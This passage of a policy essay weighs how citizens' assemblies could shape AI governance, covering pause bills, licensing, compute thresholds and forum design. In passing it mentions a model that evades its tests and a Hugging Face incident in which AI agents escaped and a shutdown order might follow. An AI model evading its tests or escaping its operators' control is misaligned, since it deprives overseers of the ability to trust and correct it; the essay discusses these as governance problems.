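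Liability has the opposite problem, because it suits present harms well but extinction badly. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* explains that insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume a company can pay for the harm afterwards, and nobody can pay for a catastrophe that leaves no one to compensate. The article therefore recommends licensing, testing before release and legal power to halt a dangerous activity, with liability as one part of the system. No forum has been asked about licensing AI developers. Canada's Citizens' Assemblies on Democratic Expression did recommend a Digital Services Regulator, a digital ombudsperson and transparency in algorithmic decisions, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*. Lawmakers could give such a regulator the power to issue licences, but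 the recommendation is not evidence that the assemblies' members would support that.

Support for a pause also depends on its terms. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* describes companion bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would forbid training systems with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison. This ban would be temporary and apply in one country, while the Project Save the World members were considering a worldwide halt when they called it unrealistic. A forum could well support one proposal and reject the other.

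Polls can't fill the gap in the table. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63% of Americans favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction until safeguards were in place. The question combined two policies, so some respondents may have said yes because of only one. When American communities voted on roughly 45 data centre measures in November 2026, about 33 restrictive ones passed, but Landes writes that voters were mostly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. The poll behind the declaration, which offered likely voters pairs of opposing statements, has similar limits.

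An alliance could begin with measures that no forum has ranked and few people oppose. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, notes that Trump can veto any bill and that overriding him takes 67 senators and 290 representatives. Wiblin expects both parties to support protecting AI model files from theft, and perhaps protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and requiring kill switches. Whistleblowers can expose biased hiring software as well as a model that evades its tests, so the people who run citizens' forums have as much reason to support protecting them as the people who fear extinction do.

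### Would a forum only ratify a conclusion already reached?

People who work on public participation have good reason to be wary of allies who have already settled on the answer. In Landemore and Tang's proposal, for example, a citizens' assembly helps AI labs only if it will hold them to a slower pace, but a free assembly might hear the evidence and decide that the present pace is acceptable. If organisers rule that out, they are recruiting citizens to approve a slowdown, but if they allow it, labs can't be sure that the assembly will hold them to one.

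An assembly could first decide freely whether developers should slow down, and under what conditions. If it chose a slowdown, a later panel could check whether labs and governments kept to the terms. The residents' board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which let Harvard's research go ahead, is a reassuring precedent for such an assembly. Safety campaigners would have to accept a similar decision on AI.

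Participation advocates might also ask whether their present partners are any better. In *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance*, DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, calls the labs' own experiments with public input "promising, but constrained". It warns that companies with a near-monopoly on expertise end up writing the terms of their own regulation. Company-sponsored forums start from the assumption that the products will exist, while a forum sponsored by a campaign for a pause could start from the assumption that they should not. Letting someone with no stake in the answer choose the question would help against both problems.

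*AI and Democratic Publics* is sceptical that small groups chosen by lot combine the public's knowledge better than ordinary politics does. It compares these groups to "lossy representations", a computing term for compressed copies that lose detail. An alliance that treated one assembly's verdict as the will of the people would invite that criticism. A verdict from several assemblies, published with their disagreements, would be harder to misuse.

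### Would a forum neglect catastrophe or misjudge it?

Safety campaigners have their own reason for doubt, since the Swiss assembly said nothing about loss of control. They might conclude that deliberation steers people towards labelling human-made art and funding retraining.

The agenda is the more likely reason participants put present harms first, since EPFL describes no hearing on catastrophic risk. If people heard a fair briefing on extinction and still put job losses first, campaigners could not blame the organisers, but they could still win the policies they want. Marta, the invented accountant, supports a pause even though she worries more about losing her job than about extinction.

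*Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes giving each concern its own forum. Juries would work in parallel on safety review, economic transition, rights and justice, and global commons, and a "meta-jury" would resolve conflicts between them. Deepfakes could not then crowd catastrophic risk out of the discussion. But each jury would naturally put its own subject first, so the meta-jury would have to weigh the subjects against each other, and its members would know each one only at second hand.

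*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* separates four tasks to give a more precise answer to the charge that ordinary people cannot judge technical thresholds. One is deciding how much risk a society will bear. Another is diagnosing a technical incident, for which assemblies are badly suited because it requires speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes information that is dangerous to share. For emergencies, the essay proposes that an assembly set the limits of official action in advance. Afterwards, an assembly can review whether officials acted legitimately.

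An incident like the Hugging Face break-in could be handled this way. An assembly might decide beforehand that a regulator can order a company to shut down a model for 30 days but must then publish its reasons. Engineers, rather than citizens, would find out how the agents escaped, and the regulator would act without convening an assembly. A year later, another assembly could examine whether the order was justified and whether the company obeyed.

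The work of setting thresholds is harder to divide between experts and citizens than the essay implies. The Sanders and Casar bills set a computing limit of 10²⁵, the figure the EU's AI Act also uses to identify models that may pose systemic risks. That amount of computing is not inherently dangerous, so choosing it as the limit meant deciding how much risk to accept and how many developers to burden. The essay assigns such value judgements to citizens. Experts could show an assembly what each possible limit would catch and miss, and the members could choose. Where experts cannot say whether a model is safe, as with Astra, engineers have no special authority to decide how to act under that uncertainty.

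The strongest remaining objection is that assemblies take time. If campaigners are right that the next year is decisive, they may prefer to spend it lobbying Congress. Landemore's chatbot consultation is one reply, but it involves the least deliberation of any form of participation. A better reply may be that assemblies and lobbying can go on at once, since an assembly's members are not the people who would lobby senators.

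### What a fair joint forum would need

Organisers would need an open agenda. A question such as "What, if anything, should governments do about advanced AI over the next ten years?" assumes neither catastrophe nor progress. Before the briefing, members could fill in a survey that lists catastrophic risk beside present harms, as the Swiss did, and rank the items as well as rating them. Repeating the survey at the end, with a control group, would show whether deliberation changed how members ranked catastrophic risk. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, observes that most people want action on AI but few agree on which issues, including existential risk, should come first. A joint forum could ask members to settle that order, which polls cannot do because they give "only broad indicators" of opinion (Frazier 2026, *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance*).

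The experts would have to disagree, and for different reasons. Each camp could nominate some witnesses and review the other's briefing, and the members should be able to call more. The briefing would also have to make small probabilities meaningful. If the chance of catastrophe is *r* each year, the chance over *n* years is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ.

A 1% yearly risk of catastrophe comes to about 18% over 20 years. Forum members who would accept the yearly figure might refuse the total. Members who think the risk is zero deserve to hear from experts who agree with them.

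The ballot should include a pause and define it. Rodriguez notes that many people who hear "slow down AI" imagine someone switching off ChatGPT, although a company can stop training stronger models and leave the existing ones running. The ballot should also include slower development, licences, the current pace and a faster one. Each option should be listed with its drawbacks, such as a delayed medicine or a lost lead over China.

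Organisers should also ask whether people would support a pause if no other country joined, if China joined, and if inspectors could verify that everybody complied. Several Project Save the World members doubted that others would observe a pause, so a single yes-or-no question would mix up what people want with what they expect of others. If support rose sharply when others were assumed to comply, that would be the first direct evidence that the public sees the race as Landemore and Tang do. If support hardly changed, opponents would be objecting to the pause itself.

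Finally, before the forum began, someone with power would have to promise to respond to it. The Global Network Initiative's *Report Launch* summarizes a meeting held around the UN process, where participants found that governments had created places to talk about AI but had not shown how anyone's input affects the outcome. OpenAI kept its promise to respond to the 2023 exercise but did not address the statements about AI taking over. A useful promise would cover every recommendation and include reasons for each refusal.

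A stronger version would attach consequences to a forum's decision. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 Americans, chosen at random for two-year terms and given three months of training, who would select three constitutions for AI models. Companies could adopt none of them, but would then lose access to federal contracts that require one. The council would have more power than any forum held so far but a much narrower agenda. Its members would choose how models should behave from a list that a government centre had screened, and could not decide that a model should not exist.

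No obvious body is ready to promise an answer to a forum that could vote for a pause. The Trump administration wants to win the AI race. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up a joint safety body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Austin criticises it because no public regulator would back it the way the Securities and Exchange Commission backs the financial industry's self-regulator. A congressional committee is a better candidate, since it can commit to a public hearing without the president's signature. The organisers of the 2027 AI summit in Geneva could also provide one of the docking points that Davies wants. Either body could publish a date by which it would answer, and if it refused a pause, the forum's members could at least read why.
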